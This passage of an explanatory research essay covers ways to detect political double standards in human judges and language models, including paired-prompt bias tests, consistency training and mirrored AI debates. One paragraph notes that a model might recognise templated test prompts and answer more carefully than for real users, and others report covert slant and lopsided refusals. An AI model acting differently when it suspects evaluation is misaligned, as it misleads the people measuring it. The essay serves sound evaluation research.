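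A study of lower courts could avoid some of these problems. Epstein and colleagues counted 3,861 free-expression cases in the federal district courts between 1953 and 2012. These courts cannot choose their cases, and many assign them to judges at random. Where they do, liberal and conservative judges on the same court should receive similar cases on average, as in a separate-judge experiment. Liberal and conservative speakers would still differ, so a researcher would need to match cases by topic.

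### Telling people to imagine the opposite

Most people who have to judge an argument can't spend years practising law, so psychologists have also tried short instructions. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) tested two instructions against the biased ratings of studies that Lord, Lepper and Ross had found five years earlier. The researchers told some people to be as fair and unbiased as possible. They told others to ask themselves whether they would have rated a study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. The second instruction reduced bias more. A parallel experiment on how people test their impressions of someone's personality gave the same result. The researchers also got people to consider the opposite without telling them to, by using materials that drew attention to the other possibility.

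People given the successful instruction have to imagine the second version of a mirrored pair. Telling them to be fair gives them nothing specific to do, and they may believe they are already being fair. The comparison also helps to answer the objection that people were only trying to please the experimenter. The request to be fair made the desired behaviour more obvious, so people who wanted to please should have responded to it at least as strongly as to the successful instruction.

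The size of the benefit is uncertain because the two experiments had only 150 participants in total, according to a library record of the article, and these were split among several instructions. One of the problems the instruction was meant to correct, that people's views become more extreme after they read mixed evidence, may also be less common than the 1979 study suggested. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* found that reading such evidence seldom makes people with moderate views more extreme, and more often moves people with no view to a moderate one. The bias in how people rate studies is better established.

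Later researchers have used "consider the opposite" differently, to mean listing reasons why one's first answer might be wrong. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer tried this on anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen. Experts who listed arguments against the number were less influenced by it. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* deals with people who go on believing a study after learning that it was invented. In one technique, they write at least three arguments for the opposite hypothesis. In another, they read three arguments that someone else has written. Considering opposing arguments may make a person less sure of his conclusion, but it does not require him to consider whether he would have accepted the same evidence from an opponent. The success of such techniques is therefore only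 indirect evidence that asking him that question would work.

Like the 1984 experiments, the studies of moral consistency from 2025 and 2026 suggest that a concrete comparison helps more than pressure to be good. In the newer studies, putting equivalent cases side by side made people more consistent, but asking about their consistency or holding them accountable did little or nothing.

Imagining the opposite may also reduce bias without making anyone apply a consistent standard. The review *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* suggests that people may split the difference between two possible answers, or become less certain and choose the middle of the scale. Suppose a judge rates a strong study 9 out of 10 when he likes its result and 5 when he does not, and rates a weak study 5 and 1. If the instruction makes him apply one standard, he might rate the strong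 study 7 and the weak study 3, whatever their results. If it only makes him uncertain, he might give everything a 5. His ratings match in both cases, but in the second he rates strong and weak research the same. Researchers cannot distinguish these outcomes if they test only one level of quality.

### Three sources of matched verdicts

A judge may give matching verdicts because he applies the same rule to both sides. He may also have noticed that someone is comparing his answers and adjusted the second to fit the first, as many people do because of the norm of even-handedness. Or he may be so strict or so lenient that he would have given the same verdict on any version of the question.

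Changing a relevant fact shows whether a judge is strict or lenient regardless of the circumstances. In the pair about the passport office, a researcher could add a second entrance that lets everyone in. A judge who thinks police may clear a sit-in only if it keeps people from something they urgently need should now let both groups stay, while a judge who would clear any sit-in will still clear both.

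For judgements of evidence and arguments, the researcher can vary whether the item deserves to be accepted. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* takes this approach to political news and separates three quantities. Truth sensitivity is how well a person distinguishes true claims from false ones, the acceptance threshold is how much it takes to convince him of anything, and myside bias is how much lower that threshold is for congenial claims. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, gives formulas for all three. Let H be the share of sound arguments that a judge accepts and F the share of unsound ones. The function *z* converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Then:

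- sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)
- threshold = −½[z(H) + z(F)]
- myside bias = threshold for uncongenial arguments − threshold for congenial arguments

The table shows three invented judges. Each cell in the second and third columns gives the share of congenial arguments the judge accepted, then the share of uncongenial ones.

| Judge | Sound arguments | Unsound arguments | Sensitivity | Average threshold | Myside bias |
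|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies one standard | 84%, 84% | 16%, 16% | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Accepts nearly everything | 90%, 90% | 90%, 90% | 0 | −1.3 | 0 |
| Favours own side | 93%, 69% | 31%, 7% | 2 | 0 | 1 |

A test of mirrored pairs that used only sound arguments would make the first two judges look almost the same. The third judge has a double standard but is much better than the second at recognising a bad argument. Removing myside bias can also make some errors more common. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* predicted that people with less myside bias would believe fewer false claims that favoured their own side but more that favoured the other side.

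The third judge might be too easy on his own side, too hard on the other, or both. *Ideologically biased evaluation of evidence* calls the first fault confirmation bias and the second disconfirmation bias. Adding arguments on nonpolitical subjects would help tell the two apart. If his threshold for those arguments is 0.5, the same as for the other side's arguments, his only fault is being too easy on his own side.

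None of these measurements shows whether a judge matched his verdicts because he noticed the comparison. The first verdict is the most useful evidence on that question. A researcher can also wait a week and give each person one randomly chosen version of a new pair on another subject. If people who judged both versions of the earlier pair show a smaller congeniality effect than people who judged only one, they learned something lasting from the comparison. If the two groups are equally biased, the comparison probably changed only their answers to the earlier pair.

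The state judges in Kahan and colleagues' study do fairly well by these criteria. They saw only one version of each problem, so they had no earlier verdict to match. Most ruled against the police officer but for the people who had left the water, so they were not simply siding with the government or with defendants. But neither problem had a version with a legally relevant change, such as an officer who did not know that the information was confidential, so it is hard to tell whether the judges were following the reasoning the law requires or a shared impression of how such cases usually end.

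Asking judges to state their rule before they know whom it will favour would help. Lilley and Wheaton (2024), in *Are Preconceptions Postconceptions?*, designed an experiment that tests a similar kind of commitment. They told one group of people a fact relevant to a political value and asked what they believed. They asked another group what they would believe if the same fact were true. People who apply a stable principle should give the same answers either way. For the sit-in, a researcher could ask one group what the police should do if the blocked office turned out to have a second entrance, and tell another group that it does have one before asking what the police should do. If people grant the exception in the hypothetical case but refuse it to their opponents once the entrance is real, they did not hold the rule they stated.

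## Mirrored prompts for language models

Lilley and Wheaton needed two groups of people because anyone who had answered the hypothetical question would remember it when answering the real one. A researcher can ask the same language model both questions, each in a new conversation. The second answer then cannot depend on the first, provided the researcher switches off any feature that saves memories between conversations.

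The researcher can also run each version many times, which wouldn't work with a person, who would remember the question. A language model's output is usually partly random, so the same prompt can produce different verdicts. Suppose the verdict is to let the left-favouring sit-in at the passport office continue in 70 of 100 runs and the right-favouring one in 50. The gap is 20 points, with a margin of error of about 13 points. Running each version 1,000 times would cut the margin to about 4.

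However, more runs don't fix a badly matched pair. A model belongs to no declared camp, so its 20-point gap could come from bias or from a stronger case on the left. One remedy is to subtract the version effect found among human judges, which was 5 points in the invented survey about the same sit-ins. If the two camps in that survey were equally biased, the model's bias is about 15 points.

Even in a new conversation, a model may be reminded to be fair before it sees either version of the question. Developers often give a model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before the user's first message, and some of these prompts ask for political balance.

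### Anthropic's paired prompts

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes an automated test for political bias in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025). The test uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, mostly from American politics. The two prompts in a pair request the same kind of work from opposing sides, for example about Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. The tasks include persuasive essays, evaluations of evidence and funny stories.

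Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, graded the answers. It scored each pair on how similar the two answers were in depth, engagement and strength of evidence, so three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would get a low score. It also recorded how often each tested model acknowledged opposing views and how often it refused the request. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its answers and refused 5% of requests.

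Anthropic published later scores in *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) and, for two models, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The most recent scores appear in The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). This article, on a machine-run website, is about a post that Anthropic published before the US midterm elections.

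| Published | Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| November 2025 | Grok 4 | 96% |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| November 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| November 2025 | GPT-5 | 89% |
| November 2025 | Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |
| April 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96% |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 95% |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | 94.9% |
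| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | 98.3% |
| October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | 99% |

Differences of a point or two mean little. In the 2025 comparison, Claude, Grok and Llama had their system prompts, while GPT-5 and Gemini had none. Anthropic also warns that scores may vary between runs by more than the reported confidence intervals. The rise from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 is larger, and neither model had a system prompt. Anthropic attributes the rise to more even treatment of requests for humorous stories that argue a position and requests to try to convince the user. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%.

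The Stochastic Parrot also tried 36 mirrored pairs of its own on Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, with a judge from outside Anthropic. The models were even-handed on 34 to 36 of the pairs. These results agree with Anthropic's figure but are a weak test of it, since 34 out of 36 is compatible with a true rate from about 82% to 98%.

The grading is harder to check than the arithmetic. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of their even-handedness grades, while human raters in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. But the six models passed about 90% of the time on average, and two graders who gave passes at random at that rate would agree on 81%. The two graders also disagreed systematically. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the gap between them was widest for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs that Claude failed, in which one answer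 only remarked that the issue was complex or one side got the more persuasive essay.

The score also doesn't measure which side a model favours. A model that scores 95% fails about 68 of the 1,350 pairs, and its score would be the same whether all 68 favoured the left or 34 favoured each side. As with human judges, the researcher needs to count how many mismatches favour each side.

### Training a model to treat both sides alike

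A model can help both sides equally often and still favour one through its choice of words. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, call this covert political bias. In their clearest example, they asked GPT-5.5 to criticise Islam and Christianity. For Islam, it declined to help with "a blanket attack on Islam or any religion" and offered a short critique of certain laws and movements. For Christianity, it gave a long list of harms, from colonialism to moral hypocrisy. The first answer's rule covers every religion, so the second answer breaks it. This is only one pair of answers, and another run might have produced different ones.

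For a systematic test, Phan and colleagues matched 50 left-coded topics with 50 right-coded ones, including Barack Obama with Ronald Reagan and gun control with Second Amendment rights. They asked models to present each topic as good, bad, right and wrong, using five sentence templates, which makes 1,000 pairs of prompts. GPT-5.5 then graded the answers in two ways:

- For Sentiment Consistency, it read both answers in a pair together and looked for differences in rhetoric, using a list of 38 techniques such as loaded words, selective examples and uneven scepticism. It graded each pair as showing no bias, slight bias or frequent bias.
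- For Helpfulness Consistency, it read each answer separately and graded it as helpful, partially helpful or unhelpful.

A higher percentage is better on both scores.

| Model | Sentiment Consistency | Helpfulness Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 20.9% | 51.6% |
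| Qwen3-14B after consistency training | 61.5% | 95.1% |

Phan and colleagues use two scores because a model can do well on either one for the wrong reason. A model that hedges about everything treats the two sides alike but is unhelpful to both. Claude 3 Opus, an older model, came close to this, with the highest Sentiment Consistency of any model they had not trained themselves (48.6%) but a Helpfulness Consistency of only 24.4%. Anthropic's system prompt shifted Claude Opus 4.7 in the same direction, raising its Sentiment Consistency to 50.8% and lowering its Helpfulness Consistency to 52.4%, so the average hardly changed.

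A model can also take the opposite shortcut and adopt whatever slant the prompt invites. Such a model is very helpful, but Phan and colleagues expect it to score badly on sentiment because each answer is manipulative. However, their scoring rule compares the two answers, and equally savage attacks on Islam and Christianity would differ little. The model would therefore score badly only if the grader also penalized slant that both answers share.

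Helpfulness Consistency has a different weakness. It averages the scores of individual answers and never compares the two sides. If partial help counts as half, a model that helped with every left-coded topic and refused every right-coded one would score 50%, the same as a model that gave partial help with everything. Phan and colleagues plot the two sides separately for Claude Opus 4.7, but the headline score combines them.

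#### How the training works

Phan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, on about 1,000 prompts. Half of them asked how good or bad a political position or figure was, and training rewarded the model more for a direct and substantive answer. The other half asked it to describe a topic. For each of these, Gemini 3.1 Pro had written one answer with a subtle left-wing slant and one with a subtle right-wing slant. During training, Gemini also judged where each new answer fell on a scale between the two.

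The reward for these descriptions is the product of a balance score and a helpfulness score, which removes most of the incentive to hedge. A substantive answer at the midpoint gets 4 × 3 = 12. A noncommittal answer at the midpoint gets 4 × 1 = 4, less than the 2 × 3 = 6 for a substantive answer with a moderate slant. An unusable answer gets 0, however balanced it is.

Qwen also improved on prompts outside its training set. Its Sentiment Consistency rose from 20.2% to 60.5% on prompts that began with "Argue that", a form the training had not used. On Anthropic's pairs, its even-handedness score rose from 82% to 98%.

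In two other held-out tests, the model made choices instead of writing. In one, it chose between outcomes that affected different numbers of people from different groups, and the researchers calculated how many people in one group it treated as worth one in another. Before training, its valuation of people with various political orientations differed from its valuation of moderates by a factor of about 28 on average. Training reduced that to about 5, which is still far from equality. In the other test, the model chose between government policies. On a scale where a language model's simulations of Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump score −11.4 and +9.7, it moved from −8.1 to −5.0, although the training had not rewarded any policy preference.

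All these scores depend on a model's grading. As a precaution, Phan and colleagues trained with one judge and tested with another, and the trained model had the best average under all four judges. The order of the other models varied more between judges. As a judge, GPT-5.5 ranked Claude Opus 4.7 above Grok 4.3 (51.8% against 48.4%), while Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked it below (41.4% against 48.5%).

### Whether the topics are mirrors

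A pair of prompts about sit-ins can differ only in the protesters' cause, but replacing Obama with Reagan also changes the decade and the president's record. An honest list of each president's failures would therefore differ in length, severity and certainty. Islam and Christianity also differ in their histories and in their position in American society, where Islam is a minority religion. If a model's answers are more careful about a minority, they may reflect a consistent principle. Researchers can test this by checking whether its answers are equally careful about Christians in a country where Christians are the minority.

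Some of the other pairs are less closely mirrored. Phan and colleagues match systemic racism with rugged individualism, and the templates ask the model to argue that each is good. Many conservatives see rugged individualism as an ideal, but the left wants to abolish systemic racism. An essay praising systemic racism would therefore serve no left-wing cause, and a model has a good reason to treat the two requests differently. Another pair matches empathy with logic, neither of which is a political position.

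Such imbalances may cancel over 50 pairs when the differences are signed, but they accumulate in Sentiment Consistency, which has no sign. A pair lowers the score whether the left-coded or the right-coded topic deserves harsher words. A perfectly fair model would therefore score below 100%, by an unknown amount. Comparing Qwen before and after training is still informative, because both scores come from the same pairs. But GPT-5.5's score of 38% does not mean that political bias explains the other 62%.

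Comparing a model's answers about two politicians from the same party would provide a baseline. If its answers about Reagan and George H. W. Bush differ almost as much as its answers about Reagan and Obama, most of the difference between the Reagan and Obama answers is not due to party. The passport-office method is stricter than this comparison.

Even with well-matched prompts, symmetry is not always desirable. Suppose one prompt asks for evidence that a policy works, the other asks for evidence that it fails, and nearly all the research supports the same conclusion. Two equally confident essays would mislead one of the readers. Phan and colleagues list false balance as a manipulative technique, and they say their training affects only positions contested between left and right, not consensus positions. But their reward has no separate term for accuracy, and it is highest at the midpoint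 between two slants that another model generated. If the left-slanted answer on a topic is nearly correct, the midpoint is a worse answer.

Symmetry is easier to defend as a standard for effort and tone than for conclusions. A model can search equally hard for evidence on both sides, use equally neutral words, and still report much more evidence on one side. A grader who rewards similar strength of evidence would give that answer a lower score, so a paired-prompt test needs a separate check on whether the claims are true.

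### How wording changes the result

Phan and colleagues used five templates that all make much the same request about the same 50 pairs of topics, but the Sentiment Consistency scores depend heavily on the template.

| Template | Grok 4.1 Fast | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| "Tell me how good X is" | 18.0% | 44.8% |
| The same, with "Don't hold back!" | 39.8% | 35.0% |
| "Tell me evidence that supports that X is good" | 38.2% | 44.5% |
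| "Write a paragraph describing how good X is" | 70.0% | 29.2% |
| "Argue that X is good" | 71.0% | 43.0% |

A researcher who used only the first template would have concluded that Claude was much more consistent than Grok, and one who used only the last would have concluded the reverse. Claude's Helpfulness Consistency varied even more. It was 38.4% when the prompt said not to hold back and 89.6% when it asked for an argument. Repeating any one of these prompts a thousand times would give a precise result, but only for that wording.

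The phrase that a researcher inserts into a template can also be slanted. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (Chalkidis, 2026) compared templated prompts with prompts that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote to imitate real users. Each set had 2,700 prompts, some neutral and some taking a side, on six disputed topics. GPT 5.4 mini answered them, and three other models rated the answers from −2 to +2, with each end representing one side of the dispute.

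Answers to neutral prompts were on average 0.48 points from the middle of the scale when the prompts were templated and 0.07 points when a model wrote them. On climate change, neutral requests for information produced a lean of −1.63 towards urgent action with templates and −0.39 without them. The templated prompts asked about "the climate change and the appropriate policy response", which presupposes that a response is needed. The templated prompts about Ukraine mentioned "the Russian invasion". These two topics accounted for 85% of the difference between the methods on neutral prompts, so templates are not always harmful. It is also uncertain whether the smaller figures are right, because Chalkidis had too few real users' prompts on most topics to measure a lean.

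A built-in slant is especially damaging in a mirrored pair because it adds to the effect of the version that leans the same way and works against the other, which can create a gap between two versions that look parallel. In requests for information about Ukraine, even templated prompts that sided with Russia produced answers that leaned 0.96 points towards Ukraine, compared with only 0.10 for the model-written ones. A writer should check that the shared wording is acceptable to both sides before swapping anything, then test several wordings and report how much the result varies.

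Templates may also reveal to a model that it is being tested. Chalkidis asked people and language models to rank prompts by how likely a real user was to have typed them. Both ranked templated prompts as the least likely, but the models did so about twice as decisively. A model that recognises a test might answer more carefully than it would for an ordinary user, though Chalkidis did not check whether this happens.

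### Even-handed writing and even-handed judging

Most of the prompts in these tests ask a model to write for one side. A model may do this equally well for both parties and still be partisan when it judges arguments. Chalkidis found that GPT 5.4 mini behaved differently when asked to write than when asked for its opinion. With the model-written prompts on climate change, requests for help with writing produced texts that scored −1.98 for users who wanted urgent action and +1.00 for users who did not. When users asked for its opinion, the answers scored −1.04 and −0.14, leaning toward urgent action for both groups. That may simply reflect the evidence on climate change.

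The same experiment in effect mirrors the user's view instead of the question. When users favoured more immigration, the model's information and opinions leaned towards their view by 0.78 to 1.62 points, but when users favoured less, its answers stayed close to neutral. A test that only asked for essays could easily miss that the model accommodated users who favoured more immigration more than those who favoured less.

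In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) asked nine models, including GPT-5 and several smaller ones, to take a position on 24 disputes, such as who owns Crimea and whether the blockade of Qatar was justified. They then reworded the questions, translated them or added arguments. The models kept the same position throughout in 118 of the 216 pairings of model and dispute, or 55%. Grok-3-mini changed its position on five disputes and Mistral-7B on 19. Language had the most influence. Models tended to support the side whose language the prompt used, so asking about the same islands in Turkish and in Greek could produce opposite verdicts.

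These changes show that many verdicts are unstable, but only some of the questions test for a double standard. Asking whether Russia was "justified" and then whether it was "unjustified" reverses the wording without swapping the sides, so a model that answers yes both times is just agreeing with however the question is worded. One pair does swap the sides, by asking whether the Palestinians, and then the Israelis, are entitled to their land. Answering yes to both gives each side the same verdict. Alali and colleagues treat a yes to each of two contrasting questions as a sign of opposite stances, so their measure could count these consistent answers as a change of stance.

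A 2025 study by Connor Huff and Caleb Lucas is closer to a mirrored pair, because it gave models hypothetical attacks by different perpetrators. According to Phan and colleagues' summary, the models were more likely to call an attack terrorism when the perpetrator was Muslim rather than Christian, and when he was right-wing rather than left-wing. Phan and colleagues code Islam as a left-wing topic, so a single left–right bias does not easily explain both results. Since terrorism usually implies a political motive, the models may also have been inferring motives, as jurors did with the protest film. Stating the motive in every version would remove that explanation.

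A researcher could give a model the pair about campus talks, along with a version in which the police cannot keep people safe, to check whether the model responds to a relevant fact. Refusals need care because leaving them out can hide a difference in how the model treats the two sides. Chalkidis left them out of the averages, and Phan and colleagues dropped Gemini 3.1 Pro from their test of policy preferences because it refused almost all the closest choices. Suppose a model allows the pro-immigration talk in 60 of 100 runs and cancels it in 40, but allows the anti-immigration talk in 30, cancels it in 20 and refuses to answer in 50. Without the refusals, it allows each talk 60% of the time and looks fair.

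## Running the test on the judges of AI debates

Irving and Askell expected debate to correct some biased judges and make others worse. Experiments on factual questions have found some of each.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. In each session, a judge decided whether a claim was true, watched two copies of GPT-4o argue about it for three rounds, and then decided again. Carro and colleagues used less familiar subjects, such as supersonic airliners and nuclear fusion, and grouped their judges by whether they started with a correct general belief about the subject. Their five experiments had 507 human participants, but the main result comes from 92 people who each read one debate and whose accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%.

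| Human judges | Correct before the debate | Correct after it |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| COVID-19, sceptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Technology, correct general belief | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| Technology, mistaken general belief | 20.0% | 44.4% |

Debate helped every group, whereas a single AI adviser arguing for an assigned answer slightly lowered overall accuracy in both studies. The technology result is weaker than it looks because, with 92 judges and two possible answers, 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing, and these judges had started about ten points below those who heard a single adviser. Prior beliefs kept much of their influence. People with the correct general belief were 42 points more accurate than people with the mistaken one before the debate, and 26 points more accurate after it.

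The two COVID-19 groups were about equally accurate throughout, but they may still have judged differently. The groups could both have scored 70% even if mainstream judges accepted too many claims that vaccines or masks work and sceptics accepted too few. A test for a double standard therefore has to record which side each error helps.

Model judges gave mixed results. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the backgrounds and beliefs of their human participants. In this role, it judged 78.5% of claims correctly after debate, compared with 70.1% for the participants. In the technology debates, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. When Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a mistaken belief, debate lowered its accuracy from 13% to 8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given the same kind of instruction, improved from 4%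 to 20%.

Liu and colleagues studied how the debaters' way of arguing affected verdicts. Each of 369 people read one debate about a detective story and chose between the culprit and an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, either the culprit's accuser or the innocent suspect's accuser used a device meant to exploit a bias: a misleading early emphasis, a logical fallacy, needless jargon or extra length. The device shifted verdicts towards the side that used it by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Liu and colleagues had first tested the debates on six language models and kept only those where the device moved at least one model towards the side using it and none away. Unscreened devices might therefore have less effect.

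All three experiments used questions with known answers, and only the detective study moved a feature from one side to the other. Carro and colleagues point out that studying polarised subjects would require measuring bias and fairness instead of accuracy.

An earlier experiment, reported in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), used questions without agreed answers. Four models debated 145 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. The judge chose the same stance in about 85% of the repeated debates on a question, although the debaters changed. Choosing at random would have produced about 60%, because one stance usually wins more often by chance. The researchers attribute the stability to the judge's prior beliefs, but they measured only the debaters' beliefs. The winning stance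 may instead have been easier to defend. A mirrored debate could help separate these explanations.

### The nearest existing studies

No published experiment appears to have shown judges an AI debate and its political mirror image. Two studies from late 2026 come close.

In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) had language models discuss 62 political propositions with simulated users. Left-wing and right-wing users each argued for both sides of every proposition. When both argued for the same position, the models endorsed left-wing users' arguments 13.6 percentage points more often than right-wing users' arguments (95% confidence interval 11.6 to 15.7). The arguments changed along with the user's politics, however, so the test was not strictly mirrored. A left-wing user might oppose a tax increase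 as a burden on workers, and a right-wing user might oppose it as state overreach. The models may have preferred the first argument whoever made it.

Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, had 20 language models play jurors of different political views in 500 invented criminal cases, each with two contrasting defendants. The simulated jurors were generally more lenient towards defendants whose background suited their politics. They heard a statement from the defendant but no reply from a debater. A model told to play a conservative juror may also show only how it expects conservatives to judge.

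### Preparing a debate for mirroring

A full test can reuse the passport-office sit-ins for and against legal abortion, with the rule that police may clear a peaceful sit-in only if it keeps people from something they urgently need. A debate also needs facts that leave the answer open. Suppose some visitors have flights within three days, the next passport office is two hours away by car, and the protesters have promised to leave at five o'clock. One debater argues that the sit-in may continue, and the other argues that the police may clear it.

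Both debaters should write each round at the same time, without seeing what the other is writing. The researcher can then print either debater's text first. If the debaters took turns, reversing the order would put replies before the arguments they answer.

The order needs to vary because its effect is hard to predict. The model judge in Carro and colleagues' 2025 experiments favoured the debater who spoke second. In the detective study, people were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when that debater spoke second. But two of the four stories always used the first order and the other two always used the second, so the difference may partly reflect which stories were harder. According to *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), models from one fairly capable family changed 12% to 15% of their verdicts when two answers swapped places. Order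 can also interact with politics. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) found that the first speaker's party influenced the direction of a debate among AI agents.

The researcher should also swap the debaters' roles. If the better debater always defends permission, the judge will look more lenient than it is. Running the debate twice, with each model defending permission once, removes this advantage from the average. With two role assignments, two printing orders and two causes, each case needs eight transcripts.

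One case is not enough, even if the researcher varies the transcripts carefully. A set of twenty cases might include blocked roads, occupied libraries and interrupted council meetings, across several political causes. Each case needs a fact sheet that both debaters receive and that judges can consult.

### Swapping the names or holding a new debate

The simplest way to make a mirrored debate is to take a finished transcript and swap the causes wherever they appear. Every argument then has the same structure, length and style in both versions. But the swap can make a true statement false. A debater might mention that Congress made it a federal crime in 1994 to block the entrance of an abortion clinic, after years of blockades by opponents of abortion. In the swapped transcript, the debater would blame those blockades on supporters of legal abortion. A judge who noticed the error could reasonably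 trust that debater less. The opponent would also look careless for not pointing it out.

To check for this, the researcher can list every factual claim in both transcripts and ask fact-checkers from both political camps to mark each one true, false or uncertain. If a claim's status changes with the swap, the researcher removes it from both versions. Telling the debaters to use only the fact sheet reduces the number of such claims. Liu and colleagues imposed a similar limit when they barred debaters from adding evidence to the detective stories. This limit makes the debate less realistic, because real debaters would bring up the history of clinic blockades.

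The alternative is to change the cause on the fact sheet and have the models debate again. Both transcripts can then use true and relevant history, but one may contain better arguments. Carro and colleagues (2025) found that all four of their models were more persuasive when they defended positions that matched their own beliefs. If a model favours legal abortion, it may defend the sit-in for that cause more effectively, and an unbiased judge would then give different verdicts.

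To check the new debates, the researcher replaces each cause with "the policy", removes details that give it away, and asks a separate group of readers who won. If the side arguing for permission wins equally often in both sets of masked debates, the new debates are probably about equally persuasive apart from the cause. The researcher also asks the readers to guess the cause, since masking has failed if most guess correctly. *Poli-Bias* (2026) used a related check on answers about international conflicts in which two countries had swapped roles. Hiding the countries' identities from the grading model made little difference to its scores.

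Asking a judge who won a debate is safer than asking it to rate the arguments' quality. In the 2025 experiments, GPT-5-chat rated debaters' arguments as clearer and more relevant when the debaters argued against their own beliefs, even though those arguments were less persuasive. Two debates could therefore get the same clarity rating and still differ in persuasiveness.

Researchers can learn most by using both methods. Name-swapped debates isolate the judge's reaction to the cause, while newly generated debates also include any difference in how the debaters argue, as real debates would. If the gap between versions is larger in the new debates, the masked readings can help show how much of the increase comes from the debaters.

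### Assigning judges and repeating debates

Human judges can answer a questionnaire about abortion and other subjects a week before reading a debate, so that the debate doesn't influence their stated views. The researcher randomly assigns each judge one transcript, keeping supporters and opponents of legal abortion balanced across the eight transcripts. The first verdicts are the main result, and some judges can read the other version later to test their consistency.

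A model can judge all eight transcripts in separate conversations, but it belongs to no declared camp, so one option is to choose models with different leanings. *PoliticsBench* (2026) used Grok-4.1 as its rightmost judge, GPT-4.1-mini as its leftmost and Claude-3.7-Sonnet in between. On average, the three judges still scored a deliberately balanced text as somewhat left-leaning, so the rightmost model available may not be as far right as conservative voters.

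Another possibility is to train two judges from the same model. Elbouanani and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-8B on matched articles from Wikipedia and from Grokipedia, an encyclopedia with more right-leaning political content. The Wikipedia copy endorsed left-wing users' arguments 13.1 points more often than right-wing users' arguments, while the Grokipedia copy favored right-wing users' arguments by 1.2 points. Because the judges differ only in their additional training, that training accounts for the difference between them. However, the comparison is between a left-leaning judge and a nearly neutral one.

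Some judges should also see an identical transcript twice, so that the researcher can correct for noise. Human judges should have at least a week between readings. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) makes this correction for model judges in twelve tests of bias. On average, a typical 2026 model changed about 10 of every 100 verdicts beyond what chance would explain. When a judge is very stable, even a few changed verdicts can be statistically significant, so the analysis also sets a minimum size for a bias, usually 5 verdicts in 100. Researchers testing political judges should likewise decide beforehand how large a gap matters.

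### A worked example

Suppose 1,600 people judge name-swapped debates based on twenty cases about abortion protests. Half support legal abortion and half oppose it, and each person reads one transcript. The table gives the share who decide that the sit-in may continue. All the numbers are invented.

| Human judges | Protest to keep abortion legal | Protest to ban abortion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
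| Supporters of legal abortion | 64% | 48% | 16 points |
| Opponents of legal abortion | 50% | 58% | −8 points |

The usual formulas give a congeniality effect of (16 + 8)/2 = 12 points and a version effect of (16 − 8)/2 = 4 points. Each has a margin of error of about 5 points, counting only chance variation in who took part. The researcher also needs to know whether the result depends on a few unusual cases. If the congeniality effects for the twenty cases, calculated separately, have a standard deviation of 16 points, the standard error of their average is 16/√20, or 3.6 points. The 95% confidence interval is then about 4.5 to 19.5 points, which is wide but entirely above zero.

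The results from these judges don't show that either camp is more biased. Even if the cases are equally strong, the camps differ by 8 points, which is within the margin of error of 10.

Permission also wins more often when its defender appears first (60%) than second (50%). Because both orders occur equally often in each version, this does not affect the results above. If the researcher had always put permission's defender first for the protest to keep abortion legal and second for the protest to ban it, the supporters' difference would have grown from 16 to 26 points, and the opponents' would have changed from −8 to 2. The congeniality effect would still be 12 points, but all the bias would seem to come from the supporters. A model judge has no opposing camp to compare with, so its whole order effect could be mistaken for political bias.

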